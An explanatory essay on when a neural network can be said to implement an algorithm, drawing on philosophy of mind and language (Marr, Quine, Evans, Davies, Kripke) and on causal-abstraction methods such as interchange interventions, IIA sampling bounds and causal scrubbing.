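# When is it warranted to say that a neural network implements a particular algorithm?

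## Functions, algorithms and implementation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in the field often claim that a network "implements" a named algorithm, such as a particular method for adding numbers or fitting a line to data. Anyone can check the network's answers, but such a claim also describes the steps that produce them. Nobody specified those steps when building the network. A researcher proposes them, usually choosing a procedure that mathematicians and programmers already know, and then looks for signs of it inside the network. Those signs may show that the network really follows the procedure, or they may reflect the researcher's choices, since someone with enough freedom in how to look could find them in almost any network.

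Historians face a similar difficulty when they restate an ancient calculation in modern algebra. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what it takes for a physical object to compute at all.

### What a trained network is

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers, with connections between them. During a calculation, each unit has a number called its activation. Each connection also has a number, called its weight, which stays the same from one calculation to the next. The activations of the first layer encode the input, such as the digits of two numbers or the words of a sentence. A unit in the next layer multiplies each activation it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the total. Its activation is therefore f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …), where the a's are the incoming activations and the w's are the weights.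 A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each later layer repeats this process, and the last layer produces the output. A run from input to output is called a forward pass. A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT performs one for each word or piece of a word that it writes.

Engineers choose the number of layers and the rule f, but the weights are set by training. They typically start out random. The training procedure runs the network on many examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. After enough rounds, the network can add, translate or play chess, although no one has specified how it should do so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) takes this as the starting point of interpretability, since developers do not understand how their own models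 do most of what they do.

What a network computes depends on both its architecture and its learned weights, as *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Even if an engineer designs one block for each part of a known algorithm, training may produce weights that make the blocks do something else.

### One sum, three methods

A function, in the mathematical sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition pairs 27 and 64 with 91, however the sum is computed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* defines an algorithm as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Here are some ways to get from 27 + 64 to 91.

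Column addition finds the sum of 27 and 64 by starting with the right-hand digits. Seven and four make eleven, so one writes 1 and carries 1. Two, six and the carried 1 make nine, so the answer is 91. A lookup table involves no adding, because it lists every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 beside its sum, 10,000 entries in all, and the entry for 27 and 64 is 91. A third method combines an estimate with the last digit. Rounded to the nearest ten, the numbers are 30 and 60, so the sum is near 90. Seven and four make a number ending in 1, so the sum must also end in 1, and the closest such number to 90 is 91. If the estimate is always within four of the true sum, this method is always right, and no list of its answers would distinguish it from column addition.

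In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system has to be explained at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The computational level covers what the system computes and what would count as a solution to its problem. Marr used the example of a cash register, which has to add. One reason is that the bill must be the same whatever order the goods are rung up in. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as cogs, transistors or nerve cells. The same algorithm can be implemented in very different physical systems, so an old mechanical cash register may add by the same procedure as a child with a pencil.

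For a trained network, we know the top level because people wrote down the training objective, and the bottom level because we can read the weights and activations. We don't know the middle level, the algorithm. The programmer who chose an ordinary program's algorithm can say what it is, but a language model's algorithm took shape during training, as Ku and colleagues stress. Interpretability researchers use "implement" for the link between the lower two levels. A system implements an algorithm when it carries out that algorithm's steps.

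The missing level matters even when the answers are right, because different algorithms can give the same answers. David Buller discusses an example of this from Owen Flanagan in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. A computer gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. An observer concludes that it computes (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, and every further test fits this formula. The programmer then explains that the last step actually adds (2n − n), not n. Flanagan was inclined to accept both formulas as explanations because they always give the same results. Buller replies that they are two hypotheses about what happens inside the machine, and that at most one is true. Procedures with the same outputs are weakly equivalent, but they are strongly equivalent only if their intermediate states also correspond one to one, in the same order. Any function that has one algorithm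 has indefinitely many, most of them only weakly equivalent to each other.

### Why the weights do not settle it

One might blame the uncertainty on poor instruments when studying a brain. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine that researchers can record every neuron and alter any of them at will. Many philosophers and psychologists have long held that thought would still lack an explanation. Researchers can already do roughly this with artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power.

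Suppose a small network adds two-digit numbers correctly and someone prints out all its weights. A reader could follow 27 + 64 through every multiplication and arrive at 91, but nothing in the printout would be labeled as carrying the one. To find a carry, the reader has to decide which activations to group together, which differences between them to ignore, and what to call the result. The weights limit these choices but do not determine them.

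Calling the forward pass itself the algorithm is a trivial use of Marr's levels, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. Every network would then have exactly one algorithm, as long as the network itself, and identifying it would teach us nothing. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) allows that a network's matrices might count as an algorithm in this sense, but also defines a stronger condition. A program P has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f sets how much shorter the description must be. If f(n) is n/1000, a network whose description is a million symbols long needs an algorithm of at most a thousand symbols. Column addition would easily fit within that limit. The same work argues that one should not expect an arbitrary setting of the weights to have any such short description. Training does not produce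 arbitrary settings, so this leaves open whether a given trained network has one, but the question of which algorithm it implements may have no short answer.

One also cannot simply pick the neatest candidate algorithm. Buller cites an experiment on human memory that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a certain digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. Apparently they went through the whole list every time, even after finding the digit. If the brain is this inefficient at such a simple task, elegance is a poor guide to what it does. Geiger and colleagues are more hopeful about simplicity, citing evidence that both people and networks tend to learn compressed solutions. If so, a compact algorithm is more likely than a sprawling one to match what training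 produced, but this is only a reason to test the compact one first.

### Attributions and projections

An attribution is a claim that a given system implements a given algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into a "what" and a "where". The what is the algorithm, such as column addition. The where maps parts of the algorithm to parts of the network. For example, it might specify which forty units hold the carry and which of their values mean 1. Without the where, an attribution gives little information about the particular network.

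An attribution is a projection when its structure comes from the interpreter's mapping, vocabulary or choice of tests rather than from the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a textbook example in which the mapping supplies all the structure. A rock in the morning sun warms through four temperatures, each one degree above the last. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, like a logic gate that keeps reversing its own output. But the alternation comes entirely from the labels. The sun drives the warming, and in the evening the same rock at the same temperature cools instead.

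Projections onto networks are usually less obvious than this. If someone tests an adding network only on sums like 21 + 34, where nothing carries, its answers will match column addition perfectly, but only because of the choice of tests. They would match a procedure that ignores every carry just as well. Naming a network's parts can have a similar effect. It is natural to call a unit that becomes active whenever the last digits total ten or more a "carry unit", but the name also suggests that the network uses the rest of the schoolbook method, for which there may be no evidence.

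Some philosophers would say that the rock differs from the calculator only in degree. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Paul Schweizer argues that implementing a procedure is never an intrinsic property of a physical system and is always ascribed by an observer. If he is right, no claim that a network implements an algorithm is true independently of an observer. Even then, only some ascriptions would help predict what a system does next. The rock's would not, and an engineer who relies on a network needs to know whether the algorithm ascribed to it would.

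### Three claims behind one verb

"The network implements column addition" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them easily.

Saying that a network implements column addition can mean that it behaves as if it used column addition, giving the same answers. The evidence for this claim is the network's outputs, so a lookup table or a good estimator would also satisfy it.

Saying that a network implements column addition can mean that its states can be matched to those of the algorithm. There is then a rule for reading the carry from the activations, and for 27 + 64 it correctly gives 1. Finding such a rule requires looking inside the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses the carry. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes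 a similar result in BERT, a language network, with random weights and no training. When the network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, could still tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. Favourable reviews use different words, and traces of those words survive a passage through random weights, which could explain the result. The network was not judging films, so a probe's success doesn't show that a network uses the property the probe detects.

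The sentence can instead mean that the network produces its answers by carrying out the steps of column addition. The tens digit then comes out as 9 because the later layers depend on whatever holds the carry. If the carry is switched off and everything else is left running, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Researchers test such claims mainly through changes like this, which they call interventions.

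The readings support different predictions about untested inputs. If we know only that a network has behaved as if it used some method, we can expect it to keep doing so on similar inputs, though even that can fail. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. Tests on lists of 30 alone would have suggested that the model was counting. A successful match supports the prediction that the probe will keep reading the carry correctly on similar sums, but not that the network's answers will be correct.

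If we know the steps that produce the answers, we can work out where they will go wrong. For 26 + 37, column addition gives 63, but the estimator that rounds both numbers gets 30 + 40 = 70 and returns the nearest number ending in 3, which is 73. A table that stops at 99 has no entry for 127 + 64, while column addition needs only one more column. One wrong entry in the table affects only one sum, whereas an error in adding 7 and 4 affects every sum in which a 7 stands above a 4.

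Geiger and colleagues add a condition to this kind of forecast, using a puzzle that psychologists give to children and apes. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". Suppose a child solves this for shapes and faces by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results. The child should also solve it for arrows pointing up or down, provided that "up, down" is represented as "different" in the form that the final comparison uses. Otherwise the child will answer wrongly even though the steps are in place. An adding network could fail on 127 + 64 in the same way if it carries correctly from units to tens but has no activations that represent the 1 in the hundreds place.

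## Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same problem about speakers of a language. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, and that linguists should find out which. A grammar here is a finite set of rules that generates all the well-formed sentences of a language and no others. Quine pointed out that different grammars can generate the same sentences, and asked what would make one of them the grammar a speaker follows.

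### Two grammars for the same sentences

Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English, one using an old-fashioned grammar modeled on Latin and the other using the linguist Otto Jespersen's streamlined grammar. Suppose that both grammars generate the same sentences (Quine admitted that the real ones do not quite) and that all the boys end up speaking alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy, because a rule fits behavior whenever it describes it truly. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who were taught it, because a rule guides behavior only when it helps cause it. Quine also required that the person know the rule and be able to state it. Both grammars fit native speakers of English, just as the law of falling bodies fits a dropped stone, but neither grammar guides them.

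Chomsky's rules fall somewhere in between, since they supposedly guide speakers who cannot state them. Quine accepted that this was possible but asked for evidence. A speaker's verdicts on sentences cannot provide it, because the two grammars agree about every sentence. Simplicity cannot provide it either. If only one grammar of manageable size existed, linguists could choose it for convenience without claiming anything about speakers' minds. Such a claim adds something only when two grammars are about equally simple. For example, one might divide the string ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Quine thought that asking speakers which division is right would not help as long as the linguist couldn't explain what the question means. The evidence would have to come from some further disposition to react in a certain way under certain conditions, perhaps to accept some ways of transforming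 a sentence and reject others.

This is a fair demand to make of interpretability researchers too, even though they can look inside the system and Quine's linguist could not.

### A hundred axioms or twenty-one

Gareth Evans gave an answer in 1981, using a language small enough to write out in full. Wright (1986) sets out and criticizes the example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The language has ten names (a, b, c, ...) and ten predicates (F, G, H, ...). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" is true when John is bald.

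A theory of meaning for this language has to give the condition under which each sentence is true. One theory lists these conditions in a hundred axioms, one per sentence. Another has ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them: a sentence is true if the thing named satisfies the predicate. The same hundred truth conditions follow from these twenty-one axioms.

Evans read each theory as a claim about what causes speakers to understand sentences as they do. The list implies that a speaker has a hundred separate internal states, while the theory that combines words implies only twenty, one for each word. In the second theory, a speaker uses two of these states to understand a sentence, and each state is used for ten sentences.

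The theories now make different predictions about learning and loss. If there is one state per word, a learner who has met "a" in some sentences and "F" in others should understand "Fa" on first hearing it. If there are a hundred separate states, the learner would have to be taught "Fa" separately. With one state per word, losing the state for "a" through illness or forgetting would remove all ten sentences containing that name. Losing "F" as well would bring the total to nineteen, because "Fa" contains both. If the speaker had memorized the list, damage could remove "Fa" alone. Evans expected neurophysiology to settle the matter eventually, but thought that patterns of learning and loss would already be strong evidence.

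This meets Quine's demand, because learning and forgetting are observable and involve more than verdicts on whole sentences. Two healthy adults who have mastered all hundred sentences behave differently only when something changes.

### What a shared cause has to do

In 1987 Martin Davies developed the idea into what philosophers call the mirror constraint, which requires the causal structure inside the speaker to mirror the structure of the theory's derivations. Wherever the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single component of the speaker must help cause the speaker's understanding of all of them. The theory of causal abstraction makes a requirement of this kind mathematically exact.

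Davies also noticed that patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts his example of a speaker who has memorized the list and stores the hundred meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. When the supply fails, the speaker loses all the sentences that contain a certain name, or all those that contain a certain predicate. The meanings are stored separately, even though the losses suggest one state per word. Davies explained that the shared cause only keeps the cells alive and is not sensitive to the information in them.

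He therefore added a test of revision. Suppose the speaker learns that "a" now names Harry. If a single state holds the meaning of "a", correcting it changes all ten sentences at once, whereas a speaker who depends on nutrients and a memorized list must correct ten cells.

Revision can even distinguish the theory with twenty-one axioms from a rival with twenty, which builds the rule for combining words into each predicate instead of giving it a separate axiom. Suppose everyone agrees to use sentences ironically from now on, so that "Fa" is true when John is not bald. A speaker with a separate combining rule needs only one revision to reverse all hundred sentences, while one with a copy of the rule in every predicate needs ten.

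The nutrient example applies almost directly to neural networks. Researchers often run a test of loss by switching off part of a network and seeing which answers get worse. Suppose that switching off one unit causes errors in every sum that needs a carry. The unit may hold the carry, or it may only keep the later layers working for those sums, as the nutrients do for the cells. Giving the unit the value it has during a sum without a carry is more informative. If the answer then drops by ten, the later layers are responding to the information in the unit.

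Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's approach to language models. Budding describes a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorized the answer to each prompt separately, or it might process all prompts about the Eiffel Tower through one shared component. It would give the same answers either way, but changing the shared component would change every answer about the tower, while changing one memorized answer would affect only that prompt.

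Davies doubted that networks of this kind could meet his condition, which requires all inputs with the same meaning to share a property that triggers the common cause. In a network, the activations for "coffee" differ somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no such property. Budding relaxes the condition and requires only that inputs with similar meanings produce activations that lie close together. Her evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The edit changed the model's answers to the prompt it targeted and to similar prompts.

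Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and there are two reasons for caution. First, closeness comes in degrees, so researchers could easily choose a threshold that suits their hypothesis. Second, an edit that spreads to many prompts proves that the edited component can control those answers, but it is weaker evidence that the component was the source of the original ones.

### Why call it knowledge, or even a rule?

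Evans called his states "tacit knowledge", and much of the criticism concerns that phrase. Wright illustrates the problem with the example of a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. Even if we say the rat believes the food is poisonous, this only leads it to avoid the food, whereas a person with that belief could also keep the food from the children, serve it to an enemy, or eat a little more each day to build up resistance. A speaker's grasp of the axiom for "a" is as limited as the rat's state, because it only helps to produce beliefs about sentences that contain "a".

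Evans accepted this, describing such states as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that these states are not knowledge of any kind, because they have no connection with reasons, justification or the speaker's own concepts. *What Every Speaker Knows* goes further and denies that speakers need to know anything interesting about their language to be competent.

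People who study networks can accept all of this. When we say that a pocket calculator carries the one, we are describing the order and effects of its internal states, and we don't have to assume it has beliefs about carrying. Researchers can therefore say that a network implements an algorithm without deciding whether its internal states count as knowledge.

Another of Wright's objections is harder to set aside. Even if all the evidence favors twenty states, it isn't clear why anyone should adopt the theory whose axioms are about names and what they refer to. One could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add the purely physical claim that some one state helps to cause the understanding of every sentence that contains "a". This predicts the same patterns of loss without claiming that the state *means* John. In a network, the corresponding claim would be that a certain unit takes part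 in all sums with a carry. A researcher who says that the unit "holds the carry" seems to be adding an interpretation.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Alexander Miller's reply that a theory which has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are officially about. Davies's revision test suggests a more concrete reply. The physical remark has to cover both which sentences the state affects and what happens when the state changes. If one change makes all ten sentences about Harry, and another makes them all about some third person, a full physical account has to list these changes and their effects. It then contains everything that the axiom for "a" was supposed to contribute. Similarly, once we know that setting the unit one way adds ten to the answer and setting it the other way does not, saying that the unit "holds the carry" adds little.

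Wright also noticed that the theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans needs only twenty states. Someone who can handle each name with any predicate, and each predicate with any name, already knows how to combine them, so nothing in the speaker corresponds to the combining axiom. Revision could again provide evidence, since a speaker who could reverse all hundred sentences with one change would have something that corresponds to that axiom. But whether a given speaker could do this is an empirical question, and it can't be settled from Evans's description of the twenty states.

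The definitions are also circular. Evans explains understanding a name by what the speaker does with predicates already understood, and explains understanding predicates by way of names. Wright allows that this circularity reflects the fact that we understand words only together with other words, but he wanted an independent description of each disposition. Identifying a carry unit is similarly circular. The unit holds a carry only because later layers use its value as one, and we recognize that they do so partly by assuming that it holds a carry. This need not undermine the interpretation if researchers test the whole arrangement together, but they can't confirm the parts one at a time.

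Davies's test also has a weakness. The nutrient story showed that a merely physical arrangement could imitate the right pattern of loss. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the possibility that a more elaborate arrangement could imitate the right pattern of revision too. To rule this out, Davies would need to explain what makes a process informational rather than merely causal, and the essay suggests that he probably cannot.

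Wright's alternative was to start from the design of a working device. To explain how pigeons find their way home, we might first write a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into a flight direction, then investigate whether pigeons embody that program. Their nerve states would not have to match its parts one to one. Wright admitted that what it means to "embody" information urgently needed clarifying. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), a survey chapter, argues that his proposal presupposes the account of Evans and Davies and so can't replace it. That seems right, because unless something connects the parts of the program with what goes on in the pigeon, any program that gets a pigeon home will qualify, even if the pigeon only fits it and isn't guided by it.

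### The program that got its queen out early

Some descriptions of a system's behavior are true and useful even though no rule inside the system corresponds to them. Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful for playing against the rival program, because one could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program amounted to an instruction or a goal to get the queen out early.

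Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how this could happen. In his example, a program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move among them. Its programmer, thinking of the later stages of the game, made it score aggressive moves highly. Early in the game, few moves by the lesser pieces are aggressive enough, so the program keeps turning to the queen. Fixing this would mean changing the scoring, which isn't specific to queens.

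Or imagine a program with poor tactics for controlling the center of the board. Good opponents frustrate those tactics until only the queen can protect the program's knights. The program's habit of moving its queen early then depends partly on its opponents, and Cummins remarks that early queen moves are really *their* goal. Against beginners the program might well not move its queen early, and anyone who still expected it to, because it "thinks it should", would be wrong.

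A program could also contain the instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins distinguishes between executing such a rule and representing it. Executing the instruction doesn't give the program a belief about queens, because the program can't reason from the rule or reconsider it. But it does carry out the rule's steps, so it implements a rule about queens, while the other two programs only behave as if they did.

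*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, takes up a related argument of Dennett's. If a chess player had to look up the rule for moving a knight before every knight move, applying that rule would take some further ability. If that ability also required looking something up, the player would never get around to moving. At some point a system has to act without consulting anything. A network might therefore move its knights correctly through many overlapping mechanisms, with no unit or group of units that represents the rule. The essay also gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search led to better positions, although it has no record of a reason anywhere.

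A researcher who finds no "knight rule" among a network's activations can't conclude that the network lacks one, because the rule may be in how the network processes positions. To find out, the researcher has to trace how the network gets from the position to the move.

### Plus, quus and forgetting to carry

In 1982, Saul Kripke published a puzzle that he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* presents it in detail. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer is obviously 125. But a skeptic suggests that this person has always used the plus sign for a different function, "quus", which Kripke writes as ⊕:

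x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x ⊕ y = 5.

All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If the sign has meant quus all along, the answer ought to be 5. The skeptic agrees that this reading is wild, but asks which fact about the person rules it out. The fact can be of any kind, including one about what goes on inside the person's head, but it must make it the case that the person meant plus and show why the person *ought* to answer 125.

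Quine's grammars agree on every sentence, so testing more sentences would never decide between them. Asking for 68 + 57 would distinguish plus from quus, but endless other functions match addition on every sum anyone has tried and differ from it elsewhere. Likewise, when a network has passed a million tests, endless functions still fit its answers and differ from one another on untested inputs.

Examining a network's internal mechanisms helps with this part of the puzzle. A network that computes quus must respond to whether a number has reached 57, and researchers can look for the mechanism that does this. If they find that the network's mechanism treats 56 and 57 alike, quus becomes a poor hypothesis. But they can perform only a finite number of interventions. A unit that acted as a carry in every experiment might do something else on untested sums, so the same puzzle arises about what the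 unit computes.

A separate demand concerns what someone ought to answer. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025) describes a man called Johnson who still has a childhood habit of forgetting to carry. For 68 + 57 he adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5, and gets 115. Left to himself, he will always do this. But he understands what addition is, and correctly answers general questions about it, such as whether it is associative. He seems to mean addition and get it wrong. Someone else might use the plus sign to mean "add each column and ignore the carries". For that person 115 would be correct, even though both of them write the same digits in the same order.

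A small network trained on sums has nothing like Johnson's general understanding of addition, so we can't use that to settle which case it is. Suppose researchers trace its steps and find that it adds the columns but never carries. One says it implements column addition with a defect, and another says it implements carry-free addition perfectly. They agree about every step and expect the same outputs, but disagree about what counts as an error. The standard for that comes from outside the mechanism, perhaps from the training process, which rewarded the answer 125. "Carry-free addition" better describes what the network does, because column addition includes a step that the network never performs.

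The question is harder to decide when the carry works most of the time, or when the answers are close but not exact, as happens with arithmetic in real language models. These failures may be slips, but a researcher who can call any wrong answer a slip can defend almost any attribution, including the claim that the network computes quus and makes unusually frequent errors. Before treating 115 as a slip, a researcher should be able to identify a carrying step that works on other sums and whatever interferes with it on this one.

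## Causal abstraction as a definition of implementation

Causal abstraction turns a requirement like Davies's mirror constraint into a condition that one can check with arithmetic. It treats the network and the algorithm as systems of causes and effects, and requires that a change to part of the network have the same consequences as the matching change to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose it as a definition of implementation for brains as well as machines.

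### Causal models and interventions

A causal model M = (V, F) consists of a set of variables V and a set of functions F, with one function for each variable that determines its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its units. Running a causal model means setting its input variables and then computing the others in order, as in a forward pass.

An intervention sets a variable X to a chosen value x and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Formally, it replaces the rule that determines X with the constant x, which gives a new model, M[X ← x]. Everything that depends on X then responds to the new value.

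In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model M on a base input b but sets X to X(s), the value it has on a source input s. The result is M[X ← X(s)](b). This is convenient for networks because the researcher can copy the activation from an input that has a carry instead of guessing which activation value represents a carry.

### "Same or different" by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through the puzzle about pairs of objects using a small algorithm with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way. The answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

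They also build a network for the same task. Each unit applies the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n). With inputs x₁ to x₄, the first layer is

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The second layer is

G₁ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄), G₂ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂), G₃ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂), G₄ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄),

and the output is y = ReLU(G₁ + G₂ − 0.99G₃ − 0.99G₄). A y of zero counts as the answer 1, and a positive y counts as 0. The last two weights have to be negative. With +0.99, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would get those inputs wrong.

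To match the two, let B₁ correspond to H₁ and H₂ together, with B₁ = 1 when H₁ = H₂ and 0 otherwise. B₂ corresponds to H₃ and H₄ in the same way. The G units correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

The base is now (1,1,0,1), and the source is (1,0,1,1), whose first two entries differ. The last column shows the base run with H₁ and H₂ set to their values from the source run.

| | Base (1,1,0,1) | Source (1,0,1,1) | Base after the swap |
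|---|---|---|---|
| H₁, H₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| H₃, H₄ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| G₁, G₂, G₃, G₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Algorithm's B₁, B₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both answers change from 0 to 1. Neither input alone produces a 1, so the network must have combined the source's first pair with the base's second rather than just reproducing the source's answer.

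We can check all the other swaps with just four cases, because the second layer uses H₁ and H₂ only through their sum, which is 0 when the pair matches and 1 when it differs, and it uses H₃ and H₄ the same way. When the two sums are equal, y is 0, and when they are unequal, y is 0.01, so the network and the algorithm always agree.

### The general condition

Call the network N and the algorithm M. An alignment assigns to each variable of M a cluster of variables in N, without overlaps, and a function from the cluster's values to the variable's values. Together, these functions give a translation τ from states of N to states of M, and a translation ω from interventions on N to interventions on M. M is a *constructive abstraction* of N if

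τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(M, ω(i))

for every intervention i that sets whole clusters to values the functions cover. In other words, one can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and both routes lead to the same place.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove that every such alignment breaks down into three operations. The first drops variables, as we did with the G units. The second merges several variables into one, as we did with H₁ and H₂. The third merges values, as when (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "differs". All three discard information, but the condition ensures that the remaining variables still affect one another as they do in the algorithm.

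The functions may leave some values uncovered, and in the example they must. Suppose someone set H₁ and H₂ both to 5 while the second pair matched. Our rule would treat these equal values as a matching pair, so the algorithm would output 1. But G₁ and G₃ would be 10, y would be 0.1, and the network would output 0. No input makes H₁ and H₂ both positive, so the alignment leaves such values out. A claim of implementation therefore applies to the network only within its normal range.

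Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also built a larger network for three shapes instead of two digits. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for swapping one comparison, and 531,441 triples for swapping both comparisons from different sources. Their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

Trained networks rarely agree so completely with an algorithm that anyone has proposed. Researchers therefore report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which is the share of interchange interventions after which the two outputs are the same. For n swaps,

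IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[output of N after the swap = output of M after the swap],

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

If researchers swap only one variable at a time, a perfect score on every variable does not show that all possible interventions have the same effect on both levels, although Méloux and colleagues interpret it that way. For example, a network might compute its answer three times in separate places and then take a majority vote. Swapping one copy would never change the output, so an algorithm in which those three variables do nothing would score 1. Researchers would have to swap two copies at once to detect the error. IIA also compares only the final outputs, so an algorithm can include an idle variable without lowering its score, as long as the researcher matches it to an idle part of the network.

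A network can score below 1 for an algorithm because of a single exception, such as treating one particular pair of different objects as if they were the same. An algorithm with that exception written into it would score 1, so strictly speaking the definition makes this the algorithm that the network implements. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that the algorithm without the exception may still explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. Calling the answer an error requires a standard from outside the mechanism, as in the case of the man who forgets to carry.

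### How much a sample of swaps can show

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could run, so researchers measure IIA on a sample of perhaps a few thousand swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies ordinary sampling theory to these scores. If n swaps are drawn independently from a fixed population, the true IIA lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.95 is compatible with a true IIA from 0.91 to 0.99. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 takes about 18,400 swaps. Even 1,000 agreements in 1,000 swaps do not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would produce that result about one time in twenty.

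These margins assume that the researcher chose n in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it is high will report inflated scores too often. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once, so they remain valid whenever the researcher stops. Reporting the best of many candidates has a similar effect, and the simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error δ by the number of candidates tried.

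The choice of swaps can matter more than their number. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer, dropping those whose activations varied least. It agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

In the same-or-different task, a careless choice of inputs can make a worthless alignment look good. Suppose a researcher matches B₁ to units that have no effect on the output. Swapping their values never changes the output, and the algorithm also predicts no change whenever the base and the source have the same value of B₁. If half of all pairs match, the base and source agree on B₁ half the time, so the alignment scores 0.50. But if the researcher draws objects at random from ten equally common kinds,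 only a tenth of pairs match, and the same alignment scores 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.

An IIA therefore means little without the sampling rule and the score that an idle part would get. Asiaee also stresses that better statistics solve only the problem of estimation. We can use them to estimate how well a proposed algorithm scores on a certain population of swaps, but this doesn't establish whether the algorithm captures the network's causal structure.

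### Changes that should make no difference

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test. The researcher makes only changes that should leave the network's behavior the same if the hypothesis is right, rather than changes that should alter its answer in a predicted way.

In one of its examples, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the same for the second, a later part checks whether either condition holds, and the third number is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the hypothesis permits running the network on the first input with A's activation taken from the second. It also permits taking anything that depends only on the third number from a random input. The full procedure starts at the output and works backward, making as many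 of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, and then compares the network's average performance with its average performance before the replacements.

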